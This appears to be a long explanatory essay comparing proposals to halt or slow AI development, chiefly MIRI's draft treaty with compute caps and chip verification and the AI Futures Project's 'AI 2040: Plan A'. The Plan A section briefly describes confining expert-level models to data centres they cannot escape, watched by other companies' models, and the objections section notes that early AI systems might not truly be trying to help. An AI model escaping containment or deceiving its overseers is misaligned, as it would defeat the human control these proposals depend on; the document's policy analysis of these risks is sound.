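A treaty between governments that do not trust each other needs a precise limit and a way to catch cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, contains a full draft of such a treaty. Superintelligence means AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to make such a system safe before they build it, and that a failure could cause human extinction. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

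### What the treaty would limit

The draft sorts training runs by their total compute:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
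- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception, for example for self-driving cars or medicine.

Developers had already passed this cap when Scher and colleagues proposed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the cap in about a day and a half. People could keep using existing models, since nobody can recall those whose parameters are public. But the draft also limits post-training, or further training of a finished model, to 10²³ FLOP, so nobody could improve the old models very much.

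The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty, and each could veto any decision. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The council could also amend the treaty for every member, so it could act faster than the members of the ozone treaty, who each had to ratify an amendment. However, other member countries would have to accept changes they had no vote on.

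Countries that joined could buy AI chips and use them under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to countries that stayed out. If any state tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters during that time.

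### Why sixteen chips

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. The owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

The number depends on how long a small cluster would need to break the training limits. With chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, the cluster performs

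16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

At that rate, an unmonitored cluster needs about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Its owner could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but the chips would probably be out of date before they reached the cap.

Scher and colleagues made assumptions that favour the cheat, namely 50% utilisation and a less precise number format in which an H100 works about twice as fast. Under these assumptions, the times fall to 7.3 days and two years.

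A hundred such clusters working together without losing efficiency could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, instead of the five years one would need. The draft therefore counts chips in different places as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same job.

The treaty text gives countries 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into declared facilities, but an appendix sets out a slower timetable. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to reach the rest. Most chips are in a few large facilities, so inspectors would cover most of the world's capacity quickly. But a cluster of just under 100 chips could exceed the training cap in four to ten months, depending on its assumed speed. Its owner would have to declare it by day 100,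 but inspectors might not be monitoring it yet.

### Restrictions on research

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap, as they weaken any compute threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at that rate.

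The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips, better ways to manufacture them, and training across scattered sites, because advances in any of these would make cheating easier to hide. Officials would either prohibit a restricted topic or allow work on it under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

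Such restrictions have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even someone outside the government. The courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. The best-known case, against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb, ended in 1979 when the government dropped it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed not to perform certain experiments with DNA. AI researchers would be harder to restrict than either group because many people in private companies already have the relevant knowledge.

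To enforce the restrictions, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. The approved list of methods provides an indirect check. If a developer asks to use an unfamiliar technique in a monitored run, inspectors can ask where it came from, though this would miss anyone who never applies for such a run.

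The cap therefore depends on the part of the treaty that is hardest to verify. Inspectors could account for every large cluster and still find that the permitted runs were producing much better models than before. The technical body would test those models and could lower the thresholds, but lower thresholds would bring smaller clusters under the treaty.

### Six stages

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign the treaty. They describe one way the United States and China might gradually become ready, and call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

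| Stage | What governments do | What this prepares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. Their governments start tracking chips and fund research on verification. | A first record of where the chips are |
| 2 | They open secure channels between officials, give notice of large training runs, and confidentially disclose their most important AI systems and data centres every year. | Figures that inspectors can later check, and report forms that other countries can use |
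| 3 | They negotiate the cap and the other restrictions, and test ways to check how chips are used. | An agreed text and procedures that work |
| 4 | The treaty takes effect. | Time for safety research |
| 5 | Countries work on controlling superintelligence and on problems such as unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. | The conditions for lifting the restrictions |
| 6 | They build superintelligence using those solutions. | |

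No date or event triggers the move from one stage to the next before the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take bigger steps as political will grows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests that this will might come from a terrorist attack that used AI, a narrowly avoided crisis, or experiments that clearly demonstrate a severe threat. Governments can also take steps out of order. For example, the hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up in 2026 belongs to stage two.

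The later stages have goals instead of triggers. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Someone would still have to decide when that record was good enough, a problem Finke found with every test of this kind.

The slow build-up also conflicts with one of Scher and colleagues' arguments. They warn that governments must halt development before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, limiting training is not enough, and governments must also control how people use it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Yet the first three stages put no limit on training. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. A year later IFP found that AI was taking over more research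 tasks, so a treaty that began now might already need the more intrusive checks.

### Locating declared chips

Inspectors can check how chips are being used only if they know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Many are in Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state, but there is a precedent for inspections there. International inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

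For chips already in use, each country would declare its data centres. Inspectors would visit them, count the chips, check the identities of a random sample and install cameras to make sure that no chips were removed. They could start immediately because they would need no new technology. They would learn the type, number and location of the chips, but not what the chips were computing. The main weakness is that a country could leave a data centre off its list.

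Chips could also report their own locations. Servers in known places would send a signal to each chip and time its reply to calculate the farthest away it could be. This would reveal only an approximate location, without any foreigner having to enter the building. But each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and if a state extracted the key, another chip could answer from the declared site while the real one worked elsewhere. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still expected two to five years of work.

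Governments would first need location checks in stage two, when they exchange lists of data centres. In the scenario, they would not yet have a right to inspect each other's sites, so they would have to compare the lists with sales records, satellite images and intelligence. Inspectors would start counting chips on site in stage four, unless the two governments agreed to trial visits earlier.

### Showing that known chips are not training a large model

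Switching a chip off is the surest way to keep it from training a model, and the draft treaty requires this whenever inspectors have no other adequate check. But these shutdowns would also stop permitted services that people use every day.

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on communication between chips especially promising. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data. Chips that answer questions with a finished model can work in small groups that send little more than text to the outside. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow connections between groups. Data centres could set up these limits with slightly modified versions of existing equipment. Inspectors would see the wiring and possibly the amount of traffic, but would not need access to any code.

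But a group of 128 chips is too large for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because at 40% utilisation it could reach the cap by itself in about seven and a half months. It would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵, so the method suits a higher cap better. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have to use smaller groups or add another check. Developers might also learn to train with less communication, and the slow connections would make it harder to offer models that produce images or video.

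Inspectors could also measure how much power the chips use, because training and inference usually produce different patterns. But a state might disguise training by running it 20% more slowly, a delay it could easily tolerate. Inspectors could make this harder by reading the code once, recording the power use of a job known to be legitimate, and later checking that the pattern had not changed. Owners would have to reveal their code briefly, but afterwards inspectors would see only power readings.

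In the staged scenario, the governments test such methods in stage three and rely on them from stage four. Baker and colleagues found that states could probably still get round both the features built into chips and the devices attached to them. They called for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the devices, so that governments find the flaws before signing.

### Confirming what a workload is

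Some data centres would be training models legally, so inspectors would also have to confirm that the chips had run the declared job. The operator would keep a log of its jobs. An inspector would choose some of them and rerun parts of them on a separate cluster that both governments trusted. If the results matched the log, the operator had probably told the truth.

Checks of this kind need to cover nearly all of a data centre's time. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, so a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only a tenth of the month's computation. A violator who spread the run over a year would use less than 1% of the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe the task as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

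This method could expose more secrets than the others, because the trusted cluster would have to receive code, data and sometimes a model's parameters. Ideally the cluster would reveal only whether a job matched the log. But a government might consider the material it handed over as sensitive as the locations of its nuclear weapons, and would worry that the cluster contained a hidden way for the other side to copy it. A dishonest operator could also write code designed to pass a check that repeats only part of a job, while doing something else. Baker and colleagues list both building trusted clusters and detecting such code as unsolved problems.

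A monitoring device beside each chip could avoid some of the copying. It would share a sealed case with the chip, compare the chip's memory with the declared job, and destroy the chip if anyone broke the seal. Inspectors might receive only a yes or no. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could develop such devices for existing chips in one to two years, and that producing and installing them would take about another year. Each government would still have to check that the other had not hidden a weakness in the device.

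The two governments could practice in stage three by repeating harmless sample jobs. They would need the full method in stage four, when developers apply for permission to train models using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Because every technical check has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent ones. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three independent checks each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, there would be a 78% chance that at least one caught it. But real checks may fail together. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence defeats both whistleblowing and interviews.

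The checks that rely on people are the closest to being ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues studied only operations that use thousands of chips for several months, so their findings are less reassuring about the much smaller clusters the draft treaty would cover.

### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals for verifying AI treaties and concluded that the search for hidden sites would fail first as dangerous training required fewer chips. Inspectors can watch a known chip however small its cluster is, and they can track new chips because so few companies make them. But a hidden site becomes harder to distinguish from an ordinary building as it gets smaller.

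A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

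Investigators can also work from sales and ownership records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the others, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

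Governments can already use satellites and spies without the other side's permission. Satellites show only the outside of a building. Spies may learn much more, but their governments may not want to share the evidence for fear of exposing them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even a disguised site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would stay hidden. They add that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

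The draft treaty also allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. A refusal would at least arouse suspicion, and Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat the refusal itself as a violation. The other government would then have to either accept the refusal or start a confrontation.

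The search for undeclared chips has to begin in stage one, even though it becomes essential in stage four. A government that planned to cheat would leave chips out of its first declarations, when nobody could inspect its data centres. If its rival didn't start looking until the treaty took effect, those chips might already be spread over many small sites.

### How high to set the cap

Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals specify thresholds. These are Scher and colleagues' draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The other four deal mainly with verification and leave the thresholds to negotiators.

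| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Clusters supervised above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | not specified | 10²⁵ FLOP | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1,000 H100s |

The 90-day run in the earlier example, at 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be illegal under the two lower caps but could go ahead with a licence under the other two. Miotti and Aguirre would therefore let governments approve new frontier models one at a time up to a ceiling, whereas Scher and colleagues want no new frontier models.

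Much of the disagreement is about how to act when nobody knows where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues prefer a low cap because setting it too high could be catastrophic, while setting it too low would forgo only the benefits of better models. They also want to allow for progress in algorithms. At the threefold yearly rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Governments that chose the higher cap would have to keep lowering it, against opposition from developers who had built their plans around it.

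A higher cap is much easier to verify. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster running at 40% utilisation would need to exceed each cap.

| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Inspectors enforcing a cap of 10²⁷ could mostly ignore sites too small for satellites to find, but under a cap of 10²⁴ they would have to find a site of 1,000 chips within a month. A single violation of the lower cap might do little harm, since dozens of existing models already exceed it, much as a nuclear test slightly over 150 kilotons brought little military advantage. The danger would come from a secret programme that kept improving its models. Scher and colleagues' low cap would give the other countries more time to discover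 such a programme before it became dangerous.

### Objections to the treaty

The treaty would delay any benefits that better models might bring to medicine, science and the economy. It would also hurt AI companies and their investors, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks but argue that people could keep using today's models and developing specialised ones, and that no other industry would accept even a 10% chance of killing everyone. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and for someone who thinks the risk is far below 10%, the treaty's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits.

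A shorter pause would require less sacrifice. Amodei thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger with another year or two, and some companies hope to have AI do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough. The first AI systems able to help might not solve the hardest problems, and people could not be sure that those systems were trying to help. Governments could end a long pause early, but a treaty written for a short one might expire before the safety research was finished.

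Many people would object to any research ban, and Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea. But they argue that without one, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually people's home computers, which they consider wrong even if it were possible. This is a strong argument for people who already accept the cap, but others could treat it as another reason to reject the whole plan.

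Tracking researchers and gathering chips into supervised buildings would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This comparison favours the treaty only if someone would otherwise build such a system fairly soon. If superintelligence is a long way off, people would live under surveillance for decades and gain little protection in return. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and shared international control as safeguards, but shared control would begin with only two governments, one of which is authoritarian.

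Other critics might find the treaty too weak because it leaves the chips in working order. A government that openly broke the treaty could start a large training run the same day, and threats of sabotage or bombing would be hard to carry out against a country with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which might force a country that cheated to spend a decade rebuilding. They decided that monitoring made this unnecessary and that keeping the chips would make the treaty easier to accept. They also mentioned switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but left these out of the draft.

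The most immediate objection is that neither government wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect this to change if leaders come to share their view of the danger. They say governments could already map the world's AI chips, pay for research on tamper-resistant hardware, train inspectors and avoid building secret data centres. Baker and colleagues want similar work to start early because governments that wait for a crisis before developing the checks may have only a few untested methods when they want an agreement.

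## AI 2040's Plan A: declare, pause, then resume together

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments would declare their chips, pause training, move the chips into data centres that both could inspect, and then resume under a capability limit that they would raise jointly. The pause would last months, whereas the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues might halt training for decades. In the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030, as the group otherwise expects.

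Plan A is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Lawfare that its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. In the new one, American leaders make only good choices, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander helped with the writing but is not a listed author, and his opinions are his own. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarised a long interview with Kokotajlo, the authors see only a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen.

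### The sequence

| Step | Date in the story | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all chips | Late 2020s | Two governments that prefer a tie to a race; joint control of chip production |
| Pause large-scale AI research | About six months in 2029 | Declarations and physical inspections |
| Move chips to shared sites | Ready in 2030 | 98.5% of existing chips located; one to two years of work on verification |
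| Resume under a rising ceiling | Early 2030s | An agreed ceiling; public research |
| Hold at the level of top human experts | Mid-2030s | Data centres that the models cannot escape |
| Go on to superintelligence | About 2040 | Strong evidence that the models are safe |

AI 2040 considers control over new chips the easy part, because so few companies design or make them. The US and Chinese governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments would trace the rest through sales records. AI 2040 estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of all chips this way.

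During the pause, inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody was running large training jobs or experiments, so neither country would have to show the other its code. After the pause, inspectors would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training, so the chips would move to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", with monitoring equipment and auditors from the other country.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that developing this equipment would take one to two years. Scher and Thiergart gave the same estimate for a similar device in 2024, so the one to two years seem to start only when somebody funds the work. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that people working on the problem have mostly agreed on a basic version, which would check declared jobs using devices fitted outside the chips and a separate cluster, though papers on the design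 were still unfinished. If the two governments started this work only when they signed, a six-month pause would have to last a year or two.

### A ceiling that both sides raise

From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would again train models and sell access to them, but only in monitored data centres and only up to the current ceiling. Both governments would raise the ceiling at the same time, and people in every country could use the new models. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for access, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but they would have little say in decisions.

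In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop rising at about the level of the best human experts. AI 2040 relies on keeping these models in guarded buildings, having models from other companies watch them, and sending anything suspicious to a person, rather than assuming that they would be trustworthy. Enormous numbers of them would then work on alignment. Once researchers had strong evidence that the models were safe, governments would give them the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people kept control of ordinary policy. In the story this handover happens around 2040, and superintelligence follows soon after.

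Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo still puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. He told 80,000 Hours, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that it was the least bad plan he knew of. He told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and he thinks the economy might double every year even during the slowdown.

Growth on that scale could upset the balance of power even if every country obeyed the ceiling on models. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they start at the same size, the American economy is about nine times larger after ten years, and the United States could overpower China without breaking any rule about training. Plan A would therefore confine the fastest AI-driven industrial growth to special zones that all parties monitor. The agreement would have to cover robot factories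 as well as chips.

### Research in the open

Before training resumed, the two governments would also require companies to make nearly all their AI research public. Anyone could read the code, study experiments as they ran, or buy time on the same chips as the companies' own researchers. The models' parameters and some of the training data would stay secret, because a stolen model would speed up a hidden programme. Data centres that only serve customers would not have to publish those customers' work.

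The AI Futures Project wants research published mainly because officials will have to decide which models and methods are too dangerous. If the research is secret, the only experts who understand it work for the companies those officials regulate. Publication would let outsiders check a company's safety claims and would expose an attempt to train a model with hidden loyalties. It would also reduce the reward for finding better algorithms, since rivals could copy them at once. One author has since conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation rather than publication.

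To protect model parameters, operators would limit the data leaving each research site to about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public database. Astral Codex Ten says that smuggling out a model over the network would take decades. At that rate, however, sending out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take less than 12 days. A model would have to be about 630 times as large for the transfer to take 20 years. Unless models become vastly larger or the limit much lower, the protection depends on someone noticing stolen parameters in the published data.

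Plan A calls for full publication, which would let hidden projects obtain the algorithms. The group roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would reach those projects, compared with 47% if companies and auditors released only edited reports and 14% if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. The group accepts the greater leakage because it fears bad regulation more than hidden projects. It also expects the leading companies and much of the American government to dislike full publication.

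Scher and colleagues, by contrast, want to ban publishing research that makes general-purpose models more capable. Some critics of Plan A agree, fearing that an open research community will find an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. The AI Futures Project answers that secrecy would not remove this danger. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and learned of such an algorithm, each government could run it without telling the other. It would instead have regulators hold back new algorithms and let companies improve their models mainly by adding chips, which inspectors can count.

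### The missing 1.5%

The authors assume that each government will hide as many chips as it can. Suppose a country has two million chips, each about as fast as an H100, and inspectors miss 1.5% of them. The 30,000 hidden chips, at 40% utilisation, perform

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days. A hidden programme could therefore exceed the threshold in California's law three times a year.

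AI 2040 allows for a much bigger programme than this, a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six days. In its scenario, the project would still be expected to need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, whereas the open race, had it continued, would have got there about a year after the date of the pause.

A secret AI project would need chips for experiments and AI agents as well as for large training runs. In AI 2040's story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research. The secret project has about 500,000, or 0.5% of those used for research.

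How much this slows the project depends on how strongly compute affects research speed. If speed rises with the square root of compute, a project with 200 times less compute is about 14 times slower, so it takes about 14 years to do a year's worth of open research. If speed rises only with the 0.3 power of compute, the same work takes about five years. This is a simplified version of AI 2040's model, but it shows how much the estimate depends on a relationship that nobody has measured well for AI that does its own research.

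The estimate also depends on security. A project that stole the parameters of a model at the ceiling would not have to train its own, and it would receive most new algorithms without having to develop them. But it would struggle to replace chips that wore out. AI 2040 also argues that other governments would probably discover a project of this size, and that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring could make them confident that no such project existed.

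Smuggling makes the 98.5% harder to achieve. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly two million. To leave only 1.5% of that total, or 30,000, unaccounted for, inspectors would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled chips, even if they had found all the others. Indictments and press investigations point to only about 300,000 smuggled chips.

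Those chips will matter less as the total grows. If China had 30 million H100-equivalents when it signed, all 660,000 would be 2.2% of its stock. But smuggling would have to stop long before then. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, about 5% of the world's frontier chips would also remain untraced even after further work.

### Why not pause for longer

Alexander gives three reasons for resuming development within a decade or two. He worries most that the agreement will collapse. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. If it collapsed, governments that had spent those years waiting would be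 in the same position as before the pause.

The next concern is a hidden project, since the authors' estimate allows only about a decade. Finally, better algorithms and chips will make dangerous training possible at smaller sites. Even without better chips, the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite would mean that in about five years, 100 chips could do what 30,000 can do now, and inspectors could not find so few. Plan A's limits on new algorithms are meant to delay this.

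Alexander adds that advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so a long delay also prolongs those dangers. The plan's main text omits this point, which he thinks is a reason to delay for decades at most.

### Destroying the new chips

If the agreement collapsed, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed it, and a new race could be faster than the one they had stopped. AI 2040 proposes destroying the chips made since the agreement began in that case. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. The countries could also build these data centres within each other's reach, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

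Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, objects to the amount of compute that would accumulate under the agreement. If the world's stock doubled every year for ten years, it would end up 1,024 times larger. If the two governments then destroyed 99% of the new chips, the remaining 1% plus the original stock would still be about 11 times what they had at the start. They would have to destroy almost all the new chips to return to their earlier position, and do so while relations were at their worst.

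Destroying chips also leaves the algorithms in place. Even if regulation held their improvement to 1.5 times a year, after ten years each old chip could do work that once needed about 58 of them. Plan A is therefore only partly reversible. In Plan A's defense, the world would also have ten years of safety research, but a government in a hurry might not use it.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman adds that making data centres easy to destroy may not make anyone safer. In a crisis, a government that expected to lose its chips might want to strike first, or to seize the other side's data centres before they could be destroyed. He also points out that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they are sovereign states with their own interests.

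### Settling disputes and staying in

Most disagreements would not justify destroying compute, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no milder procedure for settling them. It quotes an example from the story. In 2031 a Chinese company finds early signs of a method that would let a model learn on the job from fairly little data. The research is public, so experts everywhere quickly notice. The method could be extremely valuable but also dangerous, and the two governments have to decide whether to allow it.

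Under the ozone treaty, two-thirds of the members could tighten a limit for all of them. Two governments with equal votes can't form a majority when they disagree, so the result depends on the default rule. Either government can block a new method indefinitely if it is illegal until both approve it, but if it is legal until both forbid it, the less cautious government can keep it legal. The outcome could also depend on which country's companies would profit. One critic imagined an overstretched American agency receiving complaints about bias, fish and foreign rivals while a risky technique spread from company to company because nobody thought stopping it was worth a diplomatic crisis.

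Friedman's main objection is that verification does not commit a government to staying in the agreement. In the games described earlier, a good chance of detection deters secret cheating, but it does not stop a new president or party leader from leaving openly. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

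AI 2040 gives both governments a reason to stay in the agreement, since leaving would mean losing their new data centres and restarting the race. This incentive is strong while both still fear the race, but it weakens if one of them comes to think that it would win or that superintelligence is safe. The years of prosperity in the middle of the story would give both countries more to lose, but might also make the original danger seem exaggerated.

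### The case for a longer halt

The AI Futures Project calls a long shutdown Plan S and accepts that it might be better than Plan A. Supporters of Plan S expect the world to improve during the shutdown. They note that France and Germany were enemies a century ago and are now close partners, and that the United States and China might be on similar terms by 2126. Some also hope that genetic or other methods will make people more intelligent and better able to solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts this would help much for several decades, and he warns that more intelligent people might race faster.

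A halt could also be made harder to reverse by destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. Supporters of this proposal estimate that if the agreement later failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, which would give them time to negotiate another agreement. This answers Davidson's objection better than a switch in a data centre does, because there would be no large stock of new chips to destroy. It would also suit regulators who are better able to guard factories than to judge algorithms.

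AI 2040 sees a drawback in dismantling chips, because a hidden project matters more when everyone else has little compute. If a government hides 100,000 chips in a world with 200 million, it has 0.05% of the total. If other countries have dismantled all but a million, the same 100,000 chips are about 9%. Supporters of the halt reply that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would be unlikely to start a hidden project and quick to bomb another country's.

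A milder variant would limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, reversing Plan A's preference for more chips and fewer new algorithms. One contributor to the project thinks limiting chips could gain 15 to 30 years by itself, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The choice depends on whether governments would be better at keeping chips scarce or at recognising and delaying a dangerous idea.

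### What each government would gain or lose

AI 2040 argues that China would agree because it is behind. A simple calculation shows how China's incentives differ from America's. Let winning the race be worth 1, losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0, and an enforced tie 0.6. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning a race that does not end in catastrophe, and China has a 20% chance. China can expect at most 0.2 from racing, so it prefers the tie however safe it thinks AI is. The United States prefers the tie only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 25%. If the tie itself carries Kokotajlo's 15% risk, its value falls to 0.51 and the American threshold rises to about 36%.

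On these numbers, Washington would be harder to persuade than Beijing. It would give up its lead, and American companies would publish research that their Chinese competitors now have to copy or guess. In return, it would learn what nearly all of China's chips were doing, and it could slow down without wondering whether China was catching up.

China's interest is less certain than the calculation suggests. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool for industry and services, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A government with that aim has less reason to make concessions for a tie, because it does not see itself as losing a race. But it would also give up little by accepting a ceiling, provided the permitted models were good enough for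 factories and hospitals.

The Chinese leadership's interests may also differ from the country's. Public research, foreign auditors and sudden wealth for ordinary citizens could all weaken the party's control. A defender of the plan answers that losing the race would be even more dangerous for those leaders. That argument works only if the leaders believe superintelligence is close. Chinese negotiators would also have to consider what American auditors might learn about military work in the same data centres, the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

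Other countries also have bargaining power. Alexander describes the places that make chips outside the United States and China as client states "kept on very short leashes". Friedman disagrees and expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union to demand security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits. Several more negotiations would then follow an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and any of them could delay the control of new chips.

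### Diplomacy in 2026

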